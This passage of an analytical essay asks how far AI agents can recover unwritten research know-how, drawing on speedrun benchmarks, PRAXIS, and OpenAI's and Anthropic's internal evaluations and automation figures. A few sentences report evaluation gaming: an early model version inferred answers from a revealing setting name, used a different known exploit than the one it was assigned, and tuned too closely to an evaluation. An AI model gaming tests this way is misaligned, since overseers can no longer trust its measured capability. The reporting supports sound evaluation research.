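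More information sometimes made the results worse. With four of the five search methods, o3-mini did better with pseudocode alone than with all three hints. One record depended on FlexAttention, a programming tool that may have been too new for the models to have seen. When Zhao and colleagues added its documentation to the prompt, o3-mini's share of that speed-up fell from 10 to 6 per cent. Li and colleagues assume in their definition that an agent which can settle a decision with some information can still settle it with more, but their own ablation casts doubt on this. PaperRepro did worse without the filter that selects relevant papers than without any analysis of those papers. Part of that drop may have come from the practice notes, however, because PaperRepro also uses the filter's scores to group papers.

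This matters for an agent with a whole archive to read, because most of the archive will be irrelevant to any one problem. The benchmark's hints were short, correct and already in the prompt, whereas a laboratory's agent would have to find the equivalent of the pseudocode among years of superseded plans.

In another experiment, the agent had to start each record from its own previous attempt instead of the human script. With all the hints, o3-mini recovered about 60 per cent of the first speed-up, 20 per cent of the second and none of the third. It had done much better on the second when it started from the human script. Small faults in its earlier code evidently made the later changes harder to add, even though the hints described those changes in full.

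### Newer agents in the same contest

All four models date from early 2025 or before, so their absolute scores are out of date. Nobody appears to have repeated the hint experiment with models from 2026. Newer models have attempted related tasks, mostly without hints.

In *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (2026), Claude Opus 4.5 proposed changes to a NanoGPT script, ran them and built on the ones that worked. The best version cut the time to reach the target loss from 35.9 minutes to 19.7, but human contributors had been below 3 minutes since May 2025. *NanoGPT-Bench*, an evaluation by the AI company Intology, found that three coding agents recovered 9.3 per cent of human progress and spent most of their computing power on adjusting settings.

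Agents have also contributed to the contest itself. METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, classified the 77 records set by March 2026, when the time stood at 1.43 minutes. Four are credited to an AI agent together with a human. One of these came from Aster, a research agent. *Aster* (2026) reports that it cut the time from 96.8 to 95.2 seconds by making better use of the chips' memory. METR considered all four contributions shallow or moderate in depth, but not clearly different from recent human ones. It also warns that the models may have recalled relevant ideas from their training data rather than re-derived them.

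Another of the four agents, Station, found that the compiled program had been ignoring one of the settings in the script. People had missed this for months. It is a case of unrecognised knowledge in which the record was misleading as well as incomplete, because anyone reading the script would have believed that the setting was in effect.

The newest results are better. *Singularity-Bench* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Opus 5.5 matched or surpassed human baselines on its tasks, one of which is to train a small language model. In that task, all the agents chose the same standard type of model, and the best ones got more computation out of the chips. The weak programming that limited o3-mini is therefore a poor guide to what current agents could do with a good hint. These results are weaker evidence about whether agents still need the hint.

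Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) has the most useful evidence on that. The company let two coding agents, Claude Code with Opus 4.7 and Codex with GPT-5.5, work for two weeks on a version of the contest in which only the optimizer and a few related settings may change. The goal was to reach the target loss in as few training steps as possible. The agents could read the human contributors' proposals and past records, and they did about 10,000 runs. Claude Code reached the target in 2,930 steps and Codex in 2,950, against a human record of 2,990.

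In one phase, Prime Intellect required every idea to pass a novelty test, so that the agents could not just recombine published methods. Neither agent improved on the baseline. The comparison is not controlled, because forbidding an agent to use known ideas is harsher than hiding them, and the later phases also benefited from earlier work. People also intervened about 100 times, mostly to check on progress. But the agents did depend on the public record, since both winning recipes used Contra-Muon, an optimizer change that a human contributor had published. Claude Code found Contra-Muon only because the agent had stopped working and looked at the contributors' proposals again when Prime Intellect restarted it. Neither agent reliably checked for new proposals during a run.

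The agents' own experiments could also mislead. When the agents tried a new optimizer, they did not always readjust the learning rate first, so they gave up on some methods too early. Prime Intellect gives the example of SOAP, an optimizer the agents tried in the first phase. Both final recipes include a form of it. A note in the archive that SOAP had failed would have been accurate, but it would have misled any reader who did not know that the learning rate had not been readjusted.

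### Conventions that the repository does not state

In the speedrun, the agent got exactly the knowledge it needed from a hint, but an agent working on a company's software may not realise that it is missing any. *PRAXIS* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied this with programming tasks from 25 real projects, including software for reinforcement learning and for searching documents. A widely used open-source agent running on DeepSeek-V3.2 solved 19 per cent of the tasks, although it could read every file in each project.

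The researchers first gave the agent all the existing code that the correct solution depended on. This raised its success rate to about 23 per cent. They then let it explore the repository and summarise what it had learned, but this added very little.

One failed task illustrates why. The agent had to write a function that sets up a search engine for documents. Its code ran without errors but passed none of the tests, because it broke two conventions:

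- The project adds a standard piece of text to every user's query before converting the query into numbers. The documents need the same treatment, or the two sets of numbers do not match properly. The agent converted the documents without adding the text.
- Other parts of the program find their language model through a shared directory. The new function had to register its model there. Since it did not, those parts silently switched to a default model.

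The agent never looked for either convention and finished the task with no sign of doubt. Jiang and colleagues overstate the case when they conclude that such knowledge exists only in the developers' minds. No sentence in the project states the conventions, but the code that handles queries adds the text, and the other components look in the shared directory. A programmer who happened to read those files could work out what the new function had to do. In the terms used for know-how in AI training, the conventions are unrecorded but have left traces in the repository. The agent also had only the project's files, so the experiment doesn't show whether the developers had once explained the conventions in a code review or a chat.

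PRAXIS uncovers such conventions by making the agent practise. It removes the body of an existing function, asks the agent to rewrite it from a description, and runs both versions on the same inputs. When the outputs differ, the agent gets up to three rounds to find out why. If it still fails, it may look at the original. The agent then writes a short note that states the convention, when it applies, and the evidence for it. PRAXIS attaches the note to the relevant function and related ones, and shows it to any agent that later opens or edits that code. None of the practice functions appear in the test.

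| Set-up | Tasks solved (%) |
|---|---|
| Agent alone | 19.08 |
| Full system | 32.06 |
| Notes from reading the code instead of practising | 27.48 |
| Notes from practice, but retrieved by text similarity instead of shown automatically | 28.24 |

The percentages correspond to 131 tasks, of which the agent solved 25 alone, 36 with notes from reading and 42 with notes from practice. Reading therefore accounts for 11 of the 17 extra tasks, which suggests that agents can recover some tacit knowledge by reading source code. Jiang and colleagues take the third row as proof that they cannot, but that conclusion rests on a difference of only six tasks between practice and reading. The agent's earlier summaries may have helped so little because nothing brought the right sentence to its attention when it needed it.

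The gain also varies a great deal between models. GPT-5.5 rose from 16.03 to 42.75 per cent, but Alibaba's Qwen3.6-Plus rose only from 25.95 to 27.48. GPT-5.5's starting score is oddly low for a newer model, so part of its gain may come from something in the set-up that hindered it at first. On a separate set of bug-fixing tasks in scientific software, PRAXIS raised DeepSeek's success rate from 27.2 to 31.2 per cent.

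Two engineers examined 75 of the notes. About a third were rules specific to the project, such as how it calculates rewards, and most of the others covered how to call functions, what inputs they take and how to handle errors. The engineers rated the notes' truthfulness at 4.28 out of 5 on average. A developer on the project could have explained nearly all of the notes' content if asked.

### Reading compared with re-deriving

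The experiments differ on whether agents gain more from reading or from running code, mainly because they remove different things. PaperRepro does badly without execution feedback even though it can still read, and the speedrunning agents do badly without hints even though they can still run code. In most programming work, one can't replace the other, because an agent needs a description to know which change to make and a test run to check whether it made the change correctly.

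Reading is most valuable when it shortens the list of things to try. Suppose that one of 100 plausible changes would fix a problem. An agent testing them one at a time would need about 50 tests on average, but only three if an old discussion narrowed the list to five. In Prime Intellect's experiment, a run took about 1.4 hours on a single chip, so the discussion would save only about 67 chip-hours. A run the size of OPT-175B uses about 1,000 chips for 33 days, or nearly 800,000 chip-hours. No laboratory could afford 47 extra runs of that size, so an agent that had not found the discussion would have to look for a test that needs less compute or give up. All 10,000 of Prime Intellect's runs together used less than 2 per cent of the chip-hours of one run that size, although the chips were of different generations.

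So agents can re-derive know-how with few resources where a small experiment gives the same answer as a large one, or where correct behaviour is already recorded, as in PRAXIS. A laboratory has plenty of working code that its agents can use in this way. An agent that rewrites the data loader and compares the output with the original will soon discover any unwritten rule about the order of the files. An agent cannot use the same method to learn why the team chose the proportions of the data mixture, because the old script contains the numbers but no quick test of whether they were right.

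Re-deriving would still have an advantage over a better archive, because experiments can contradict the record. Somebody had to check what the speedrun program did to find out that it ignored a setting, which a more careful reading of the script would not necessarily have revealed.

When knowledge has been recorded, the practical difficulty is getting an agent to consult the right record when it has no reason to suspect that one exists. The agents in both PRAXIS and Prime Intellect's runs often did not look. PRAXIS addresses this by attaching each note to the code it concerns. If a laboratory did the same with its chat threads, an agent about to cut the 8,000-step warm-up back to 2,000 would see the engineer's explanation before making the change.

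## OpenAI's tests on real bugs from its own research

The agents in PRAXIS and the speedrunning benchmark worked on public code, which only roughly resembles what an agent would find inside a frontier laboratory. OpenAI has tested its models on problems that delayed its own researchers, and it reports the results in its system cards, the safety reports it publishes with new models.

OpenAI runs these tests for its Preparedness Framework, a policy that ties safeguards to levels of dangerous capability. Its card for GPT-5.4 defines the High level of AI self-improvement as equivalent to a "performant mid-career research engineer". The tests are meant to show whether a model has reached that level, not where it gets its knowledge.

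### OpenAI-Proof Q&A

OpenAI describes a test called OpenAI-Proof Q&A in its August 2025 system card for GPT-5. The test consists of 20 research and engineering problems that each delayed a major project at the company by at least a day. Some influenced the outcome of large training runs and launches. The test is called "OpenAI-Proof" because a team at OpenAI needed more than a day to solve each problem.

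The model had to find and explain the cause of a problem, typically an unexpected drop in performance, a strange training measurement or a subtle mistake in the code. OpenAI gave it a container (a sealed-off computing environment) with access to code and "run artifacts", the files a run leaves behind. In the GPT-5.4 card, OpenAI describes the material as historical code, logs and experiment data, and does not mention chat threads, design documents or meeting notes. The model may therefore have seen only the automatic part of the record, without the writing in which engineers are most likely to explain their reasoning.

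OpenAI has not published the problems, but one might resemble this invented example. After a training run restarts, the loss falls faster than before, yet the model's test scores do not improve. The data loader has gone back to the beginning, so the model is training again on texts it has already learned. To find the cause, an agent would have to compare the loader's code with the log of files it had served.

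The scores are pass@1, the rate at which a single attempt succeeds. OpenAI does not say who or what judged the explanations, or how closely an answer had to match the team's own diagnosis.

| System card | Best model named | Score (%) | Equivalent out of 20 problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | gpt-5-thinking | 2 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.2-Codex | 8.33 | 1.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.3-Codex | 5.8 | 1.2 |

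The best of the three models compared in OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) was an older one, which scored 5.8 per cent. In *GPT 5.5*, a review of that card, the blogger thezvi reports that GPT-5.5 scored 1.7 per cent and calls this a regression, but the difference is less than one problem out of 20. One solved problem would be worth 5 per cent, so to arrive at a score as low as 1.7, OpenAI must have averaged several attempts at each problem, unless it gave partial credit. A model that scored 2 per cent may have solved one problem in some of its attempts.

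The same models did much better on Monorepo-Bench, where they had to reproduce changes that a programmer might make to a large internal repository. By July 2026 OpenAI considered that test close to saturated, with scores too near the top to separate good models from better ones. So its models could work in private code when somebody told them what to change. The instruction helped a lot, because it came from a person who already knew what the change should do. In OpenAI-Proof Q&A, the models started from a symptom and had to find out what was wrong.

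### Why OpenAI dropped the test

In April 2026 OpenAI used OpenAI-Proof Q&A as part of its evidence that GPT-5.5 was below the High level, but it dropped the test in July. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) explains that a review found some of the problems "not solvable under test conditions", which made the overall results harder to interpret.

Whether the test is evidence for a tacit barrier now depends on why some of the problems were unsolvable. OpenAI does not say why, or how many there were. Before the review, a believer in the barrier could have cited the test as strong evidence, because the models had OpenAI's own code and logs and still failed in more than nine out of ten attempts. Apparently the staff knew something they had not written down. There are at least four possible explanations for the unsolvable problems, with very different implications.

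| Possible reason | What it would mean for the tacit barrier |
|---|---|
| The container lacked a log or chat thread that the team had used | Nothing; the knowledge was recorded, but the model did not receive it |
| The diagnosis required rerunning a job on many chips | Little; the model could not re-derive the answer without the hardware |
| The team had relied on something an engineer remembered | Some support; the knowledge was sayable but unrecorded |
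| The reference answer was wrong, or the grading too strict | Nothing; the test was faulty |

Faulty problems probably don't account for all of the failures. If 10 of the 20 problems were unsolvable, GPT-5.2-Codex's score of 8.33 per cent would rise to about 17 per cent of the remainder, and if 15 were unsolvable, to 33 per cent. Either way, the model would still have failed on most of the problems that could be solved with what was in the container. So the low scores were due partly to weak models and partly to unsolvable problems, only some of which, if any, involved knowledge that nobody had written down.

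### The Internal Research Debugging Evaluation

OpenAI had already introduced another debugging test in the GPT-5.5 card, alongside the old one. This test, the Internal Research Debugging Evaluation, uses 41 real bugs from the company's research experiments, which had taken experienced researchers hours to days to fix. It includes six tasks about alignment, which is whether a model behaves as its developers intend. In these, the model must rediscover misbehaviour or a faulty training environment that OpenAI had found in real experiments, without being told what to look for. It is unclear whether the six are among the 41.

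OpenAI expects debugging to be an early sign of wider research ability, because many debugging tasks require searching through a lot of information but no new infrastructure. This also makes the test unusually relevant to the tacit barrier, since an agent with access to a laboratory's records would also be searching through existing information.

GPT-5.5's median score in April 2026 was 50.5 per cent, not significantly better than GPT-5.4's. In July, OpenAI reported that the larger GPT-5.6 models, Sol and Terra, had improved "meaningfully". It plotted their results at different levels of reasoning effort (roughly how long a model thinks before answering) rather than giving a single score. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model* reports that Sol beat GPT-5.5 by 16 points on OpenAI's self-improvement suite as a whole. That suite also covers tasks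 such as optimising code for chips and improving another model, so the figure doesn't show whether Sol is better at debugging.

According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Astra scored 78.05 per cent in September. OpenAI considers this below its "indicative threshold" for High capability, though it does not give the threshold as a number in its discussion. GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which OpenAI added to the card later that month, scored slightly lower than their predecessors.

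Astra's score matches solving 32 of 41 bugs. GPT-5.5's 50.5 per cent does not match any whole number out of 41, so OpenAI may give partial credit or combine several attempts. The sample is also small. If the 41 bugs were drawn at random from a larger set of similar bugs, 32 successes would be compatible with a true success rate between about 63 and 88 per cent.

The improvement between April and September, equivalent to about 11 bugs, is more informative than either score. If OpenAI gave both models the same material, the information needed to solve those bugs was already there when GPT-5.5 failed to use it. An estimate in April that the records lacked half of the necessary know-how would then have been much too high. The nine or so bugs that Astra did not solve may likewise have needed only a better model, or they may have needed something that nobody recorded.

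### What a solved bug shows

When a model solves one of these bugs, it uses only the material it was given, what it learned in training, and what it can find out by running code. It does this without asking the researchers who first fixed the bug, who may have relied on years of experience at OpenAI. This counts against the second premise of the tacit barrier argument, that know-how missing from publications is missing from writing altogether.

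However, OpenAI needed answers to grade against, so it chose bugs that somebody had already solved and could explain. The test therefore leaves out problems that nobody solved or noticed, and will contain little of the unrecognised knowledge that caused the most trouble in the Fogbank case. The impurity missing from Fogbank would have made an excellent test question in 2009, but nobody could have written it in 2007.

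Somebody had also noticed that each of these experiments was going wrong, which is often the hard part in practice. If a new data filter makes a team's model worse at navigating websites and nobody notices, the team may not look for a bug. The six alignment tasks come closer to this situation because the model being tested is not told what to look for, but OpenAI does not discuss their results separately.

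The selection also has an opposite effect. It leaves out bugs that took a researcher ten minutes, although these probably make up most of the bugs in a working week. A model that solves 78 per cent of the difficult bugs would presumably solve a larger share of the easier ones.

The results also depend on what counts as solving a task. In a second analysis in the GPT-5.5 card, OpenAI groups the same tasks by very rough estimates of how long each would have taken an experienced researcher. A model passes if it provides any help that would unblock the user, including a partial explanation of the cause. This is a sensible measure of usefulness to a researcher, who completes a partial explanation with her own know-how, but an agent working alone would have nobody to do this. Even by this generous standard, GPT-5.5 became less reliable as the tasks got longer.

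Another problem with using old bugs is that the records may contain the answer. If the change history in the container runs past the date of the repair, the model can read the commit that fixed the bug. OpenAI does not say where it cut the records off. Its other tests show how easily such clues get through. In a biology test, some early versions of Astra inferred the number of correct answers from a setting whose name included "single_true". In a security test, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, then remembered a different published one and used that. The debugging problems are internal, so Astra is unlikely to have read about them on the public web, but OpenAI does not discuss whether they could have entered Astra's training data another way.

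### A comparison with and without the records

OpenAI reports no results for the same bugs without the records, so its results don't show how much the records contributed to Astra's 78 per cent. Many bugs in machine-learning code are familiar, such as a learning rate that resets after a restart. A model trained on millions of public programs may recognise these without the records, as an experienced engineer from another company would. Other bugs make sense only to someone who knows what the team had changed.

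To measure the bypassed share, OpenAI would need to give the same model the same bugs under several conditions:

1. The model gets a description of the symptom and the faulty code.
2. It also gets the change history, run logs and experiment tracker.
3. It also gets the laboratory's chat, documents and meeting transcripts.
4. It can also put questions to the engineers involved, who answer factual questions but do not help with the reasoning.

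In every condition, the records should end when the bug was reported, so that they exclude the repair and the team's discussion of it. The model should have the same number of attempts and the same computing budget each time. Running each condition twice, with and without permission to execute code, would separate what the model reads from what it re-derives.

Let nᵢ be the model's chance of solving bug i in the first condition, rᵢ its chance in the third, and pᵢ its chance in the fourth. Let wᵢ be the importance of the bug, such as the number of days it delayed a project. The bypassed share for these bugs is then

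b = Σ wᵢ(rᵢ − nᵢ) / Σ wᵢ(pᵢ − nᵢ)

The numerator is the benefit that comes from records, and the denominator is the total benefit of the laboratory's own know-how, recorded or not. The published score alone does not determine this share. Suppose all the bugs are equally important, Astra's 78 per cent corresponds to the third condition, and it would solve 90 per cent if it could also question the engineers. The bypassed share would then be 8/20, or 40 per cent, if Astra could solve 70 per cent from the code alone, but 68/80, or 85 per cent, if it could solve only 10 per cent that way.

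The measure has some weaknesses. Even the first condition includes an internal record, the faulty code, because an agent cannot debug a program it cannot see. The measure therefore excludes any know-how the agent picks up from that code. It also excludes bugs that stay unsolved in the fourth condition, although some of them may depend on knowledge that the engineers have but cannot put into words, and others on knowledge that nobody has.

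OpenAI could improve the test by giving the agent new bugs as they arise, before anyone knows the cause, and counting those that nobody ever solves. It could also ask an experienced researcher from another team to work from the same container. If that researcher also fails, OpenAI should check whether the container lacks something before blaming the model. Such a check might have exposed the unsolvable problems in OpenAI-Proof Q&A much earlier.

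With 41 bugs, the experiment could detect a large effect of the records but not a difference of two or three bugs. It would still take OpenAI little work, because the company already has the problems and a way of grading the answers. The most likely reason it has not published such a comparison is that the Preparedness Framework doesn't call for one. To decide on safeguards, the company needs to know how well a model performs with everything available. OpenAI's figures on how many of its staff use agents each day cannot replace the experiment, because those employees fill in whatever the records lack.

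The same treatment would suit KernelGen 1P, another test in the suite, in which the model writes kernels (small, heavily optimised programs that run on a chip) for OpenAI's own hardware. A model could have learned little about that hardware from public text, so it must rely on the reference materials OpenAI supplies and the results of its own trials. OpenAI reports that Astra performs strongly. Repeating the test without the reference materials would show how much of that performance came from reading them.

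### What the small training test leaves out

All of this concerns finding faults in experiments that somebody else designed. OpenAI also tests whether its models can improve a training run, using a task called NanoGPT that resembles the public speedrunning benchmark. The agent gets one H100, a powerful chip for training AI models, and must edit a training script so that a small language model reaches a target score as quickly as possible. The reward is

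(t_baseline − t_trial) / t_baseline

where t_baseline is the original training time and t_trial is the agent's. OpenAI sets negative values to zero. The best human solution scores 72.38 per cent, which would mean cutting an hour of training to about 17 minutes. In the PDF version of the GPT-5.6 card, OpenAI links to a record in the public contest from November 2024. If that is the human solution it has in mind, it is an old one, and contributors to the contest have since become much faster.

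GPT-5.6 Sol did substantially better than GPT-5.5 on this task, and Astra did better still. But OpenAI cautions that the task does not demonstrate an ability to "design, derisk, and operate" pretraining runs at frontier scale, and repeats the caution in the Astra card. Derisking a run means using smaller trials to look for what might fail at full size. Such trials misled Marin's team about its 32B model.

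In the NanoGPT task, the agent trains the same model it will be judged on, gets a clear score, and can try again with little compute. It doesn't need internal records, because much has been published about training small models quickly. A high score is therefore almost no evidence about the bypassed share at frontier scale.

Another small task in the suite did expose a weakness in judgement. In PostTrainBench Lite, the agent has five hours and one chip to improve an existing open model on a given benchmark. It has internet access and a collection of public datasets, and must choose the data, training method and settings. OpenAI found that the GPT-5.6 models outperformed GPT-5.5 but often settled on a narrow set of strategies, and could not yet reliably design and carry out a full training recipe for different models and goals. With more reasoning effort, they sometimes tuned their work too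 closely to the evaluation, which OpenAI calls a poor research decision.

Missing internal records can't be the main reason for this, since the task depends on public models and data. The models may have lacked the judgement that researchers develop by training many models and seeing which choices they regret.

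## Agents at work inside OpenAI and Anthropic

A model in OpenAI's debugging tests can use only the files in its container, but in daily research the person who set the task can correct the agent and tell it anything missing from the records. Figures on everyday use therefore give some idea of how often people have to intervene, although neither OpenAI nor Anthropic collected them to study tacit knowledge.

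OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 6 September, describes how much the company's researchers relied on agents. By mid-August the median researcher used more than $600 worth of computing a day on them, at the prices OpenAI charges customers. Across the research organisation, agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work. Mink, in *OpenAI’s research agents show how frontier labs could compound their advantage*, points out that this figure measures running time, not useful research. OpenAI also announced that it now had an automated "research intern", meaning a system that carries out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

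### Fewer questions for colleagues

OpenAI's researchers have begun asking one another for technical help less often. The number of new posts per day fell in one of the main internal channels for these requests. Attendance also declined during 2026 at the office hours that several teams held for researchers whose experiments would not run, and one team stopped holding them to work on other improvements to its systems. OpenAI links the decline to its agents, which employees describe as excellent at troubleshooting the company's research infrastructure.

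People usually turn to a help channel when the documentation doesn't answer their question. They might learn that one queue rejects large jobs on Mondays, or that an error message about memory really means an expired password. To a newcomer, this looks like tacit knowledge because only colleagues seem to have it. If an agent can now supply the answer, it must have found it in the code, the documents or an old thread, or worked it out by running something, without anyone passing it on in person.

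Another reason to take the decline seriously is that researchers were running more experiments, which would normally mean more questions. According to the same report, the number of experiments per active experimenter in August was the highest since OpenAI began tracking it in January 2025. Growth in OpenAI's computing power helps explain the extra experiments, but not why researchers needed less help with them.

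There are other possible explanations for the empty office hours:

- Many faults may need only general programming skill, so an agent can fix them without any of the laboratory's own know-how.
- The infrastructure may have become more reliable, so that fewer things go wrong.
- Researchers may be asking in private messages. OpenAI says that, to its knowledge, the questions have not moved to another support channel run by people, but this does not cover direct messages to a helpful colleague.
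- The figure counts new posts and leaves out replies. If agents deal with the easy questions, the remaining ones may lead to longer discussions.
- Researchers may be settling for worse answers, such as a workaround that an experienced engineer would have advised against.

General programming skill probably explains much of the decline, but some faults in a private cluster must depend on how OpenAI built it. An outsider could not diagnose those faults without studying the cluster's code or experimenting on it.

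The posts that still appear in the channel would be more informative than the missing ones. If OpenAI checked whether its records already contained the answers to these questions, it would learn how often its agents fail to find recorded knowledge and how often the knowledge was never recorded.

### What people still have to add

OpenAI also used an agent to judge whether other agents had succeeded at the tasks researchers gave them, excluding tasks with uncertain outcomes. Success rates generally rose between January and July. But over half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention.

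OpenAI doesn't say what the interventions contributed. Suppose an agent is trying to find out why a new model scores lower on a programming test. The researcher might write any of these messages:

- "The copy of the test on the shared drive is out of date." This is a fact. It may be missing from the records, or the agent may have overlooked it.
- "Don't fix it, I only need to know whether the drop is real." This is a goal, which the researcher may have formed that morning.
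- "Half a point is noise. Look at the change to the data instead." This is a judgement about what deserves attention.

A better archive could make only the message about the test unnecessary. No archive contains a goal that somebody has just thought of, but such a goal can be stated in a sentence, so it is hardly a barrier. The judgement is closest to what Polanyi meant by tacit knowledge, although past experiments might show how large a difference must be to count as more than noise. A researcher may also intervene merely to approve an action or out of impatience.

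The published figure doesn't show how often an intervention supplied a fact that no record contained. If 55 per cent of the successful tasks involved an intervention, and the intervention supplied such a fact in one in five of those tasks, missing facts mattered in 11 per cent of the successes. If it did so in four in five, the share would be 44 per cent. OpenAI already has data that could narrow this range. It could sort the messages and search its records for each fact.

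Unlike advice given in a corridor, a typed intervention leaves a record. When the researcher tells the agent about the outdated test, the session log records something that could be put into words but hadn't been written down. If the company keeps the log and lets later agents search it, nobody should have to supply the same fact twice. Mink expects researchers to get better at assigning tasks to agents and managing interventions, which gives their laboratory a head start. Much of this skill should leave traces too, since the instructions are text.

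OpenAI also sorted its agents' output by type of work, using a scheme from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI. The scheme divides research into deciding what to work on, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. In January most of the output was research and infrastructure code. By August every category had grown, notably technical help and monitoring runs, but high-level planning was still a minimal share.

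Planning's small share of the tokens is weaker evidence about the limits of agents than it seems. An agent may write thousands of tokens to replace a data loader, while a decision to abandon a project takes one sentence. Planning would probably be a small share of the words that human researchers type, too. OpenAI says more directly that people still set priorities and judge which results to pursue, but a company might keep those decisions for people even if agents could make them well.

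Anthropic has tried to measure one kind of research judgement separately. According to gentic.news's summary of Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the company compared models' and researchers' choices of the next step in research sessions. The best model's choice was better than the researcher's 51 per cent of the time in November 2025 and 64 per cent in April 2026. If the model could read the session up to that point, it had many of the same facts as the researcher, so the comparison largely tested judgement. The result depends on how Anthropic decided which step was better. Choosing the next step is also easier than choosing the project, and according to the summary, people are still better at choosing problems and recognising dead ends.

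### The work that Claude leads

Anthropic has gone further than OpenAI in putting a single number on the division of labour. In September 2026, its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced an R&D Automation Index, which estimates how much of the company's AI research and development its Claude models perform, and how independently.

The levels come from Epoch AI and run from AL0, with no AI involved, to AL5. At AL3 the AI does large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", it completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. At AL5 it would find a problem, work out a solution, and develop, test and deploy it without human involvement. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude led less than 1 per cent of the work in February and 26 per cent in August.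 By then, more than 90 per cent of the work was at AL3 or AL4, and none of the areas Anthropic measured had reached AL5.

Anthropic based these estimates on internal work records, including Slack messages. The company acknowledges that its own models made the ratings, so Claude was in effect assessing itself. The choice of records may be a bigger problem. Conversations over lunch and time spent studying a loss curve leave little trace on Slack, and strictly tacit knowledge probably matters most in such work. The 26 per cent may therefore be too high as a share of everything Anthropic's researchers do.

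The method indicates that Anthropic lets its models read at least some internal chat, but its working agents may not be able to read as much. About 30,000 of these agents were active at any one time in August on the company's most-used internal platform, and an agent that tidies up code needs access to the company's Slack less than a model that rates the company's work does.

Such a rapid rise, like the improvement in OpenAI's debugging scores, suggests that the models became better at using existing records. Anthropic may also have given its agents access to more of its records, which would itself be a way around the tacit barrier. Or its staff may have become more willing to hand over whole tasks, in which case the rise would be little evidence of where the know-how came from.

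Even at AL4, a person writes the prompt and supervises the result, so the index does not estimate the bypassed share. For example, a researcher who asks Claude to "find out why the small runs disagree with the large one" has already decided that the disagreement matters.

METR has since examined Anthropic's progress from inside the company, where it worked from 12 August to 29 October. Its main finding, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), is that Anthropic's models are improving at well-defined tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR considers anything from 1.3 to 3 times possible. It attributes roughly 80 per cent of the acceleration to the use of AI, again with great uncertainty. Staff told METR that research was advancing mainly through AI assistance and less through fully autonomous contributions.

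The staff's estimates of their own productivity were much higher. In informal Slack polls, users of the best internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, because people had answered with little thought and because speeding up individuals does not speed up the whole company by the same amount.

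Readers cannot check much of this reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the decision in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He wrote that explaining what was driving the speed-up was commercially sensitive and risked "handing out a roadmap" to others.

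The redactions are weak evidence that the knowledge behind the speed-up is not wholly tacit, since Anthropic evidently believes a rival could gain something from a few pages of prose. If that knowledge could pass only between people working side by side, as the builders of TEA lasers found, a written account would give little away. Anthropic may be overcautious. A roadmap only lists directions worth trying, though such a list can help a great deal, as the hints did in the speedrunning experiments.

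### Two unpublished papers

One way to learn what people add to an agent's work is to have the agent work without them. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) took the central questions of two papers that had been submitted to the NeurIPS conference but not yet made public. They gave each question to an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 and asked the papers' authors to review what it produced. One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them. The other was how to detect when the data fed to TabPFN, a model for analysing tables, have changed in character.

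The authors wrote the questions without hinting at promising approaches. Each agent had six days, including a one-day extension, $3,000 for running the model, separate credit for GPU experiments, its own virtual machine and access to the open web. It could also send drafts to several AI reviewing tools. Like an outsider, it did not have the authors' paper, findings or working notes.

The agents handled all the research engineering, though people had to fix a bug in the software that ran them. The agents ran hundreds of experiments, and when four rented machines kept crashing, one agent traced the fault to a missing directory. Nine of the 11 collaborators who answered a survey question beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck in a loop of errors.

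Both authors nevertheless rejected the papers, giving them 2 and 1 on a scale of 1 to 6. They liked the literature reviews and thought the agents' first hypotheses resembled their own early ideas. But they objected that the agents tested their ideas on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets, and dropped the most ambitious ideas when these tests failed. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. The TabPFN agent discarded six approaches in 14 hours, then argued that no such detector could work. Viet Nguyen, the author who reviewed it, called this inference "a huge leap".

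The agents had read most of these criticisms already, because their own AI reviewer had made them.

| Paper | Original author's objection | Agent's own final review |
|---|---|---|
| Personas | The five main traits look hand-picked | The traits are hand-picked and make the test as easy as possible |
| Personas | The measure may be circular | A fixed list of words may measure the topic instead of wordiness |
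| TabPFN | A few failures do not justify a general claim | Six failed statistics do not show that there is no advantage |
| TabPFN | The work adds little to earlier papers | The work largely confirms what people already believed |

Missing information therefore can't be the main explanation for how the agents handled criticism. They responded to fundamental objections by narrowing their claims and adding caveats, although they still had the time and money to start again. Both agents finished with more than half of their budget for running the model unspent. The AI reviews had listed serious objections among many minor ones, and the agents gave the two kinds similar weight. A supervisor could have told them in a line or two which objections were serious.

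It is less clear whether the authors' own records would have helped. Months of notes would have shown an agent which approaches had failed and how large an experiment the authors considered convincing. The agent might have learned from them when to persist, or it might have treated them as it treated the reviews. Kirgis and colleagues could test this by repeating the experiment with the notes included.

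The study covers only two papers, too few to estimate how often agents would fail at other kinds of research. The reviewers knew that an AI system had written the papers, and may have preferred their own approach. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of their core team are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near. They repeated the TabPFN task with GPT-5.6 Sol and saw many of the same failures, although that agent found a real dataset with the right kind of change. Both models tested are older than GPT-6 Astra.

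AI systems still do much better on more closely defined work. Anthropic reports that systems given the code and data behind published papers could reproduce the results about 20 per cent of the time in 2024, and had reached the top of the same benchmark fifteen months later. In that test, someone else had already decided which experiments were worth running.

### Stale, contradictory and restricted records

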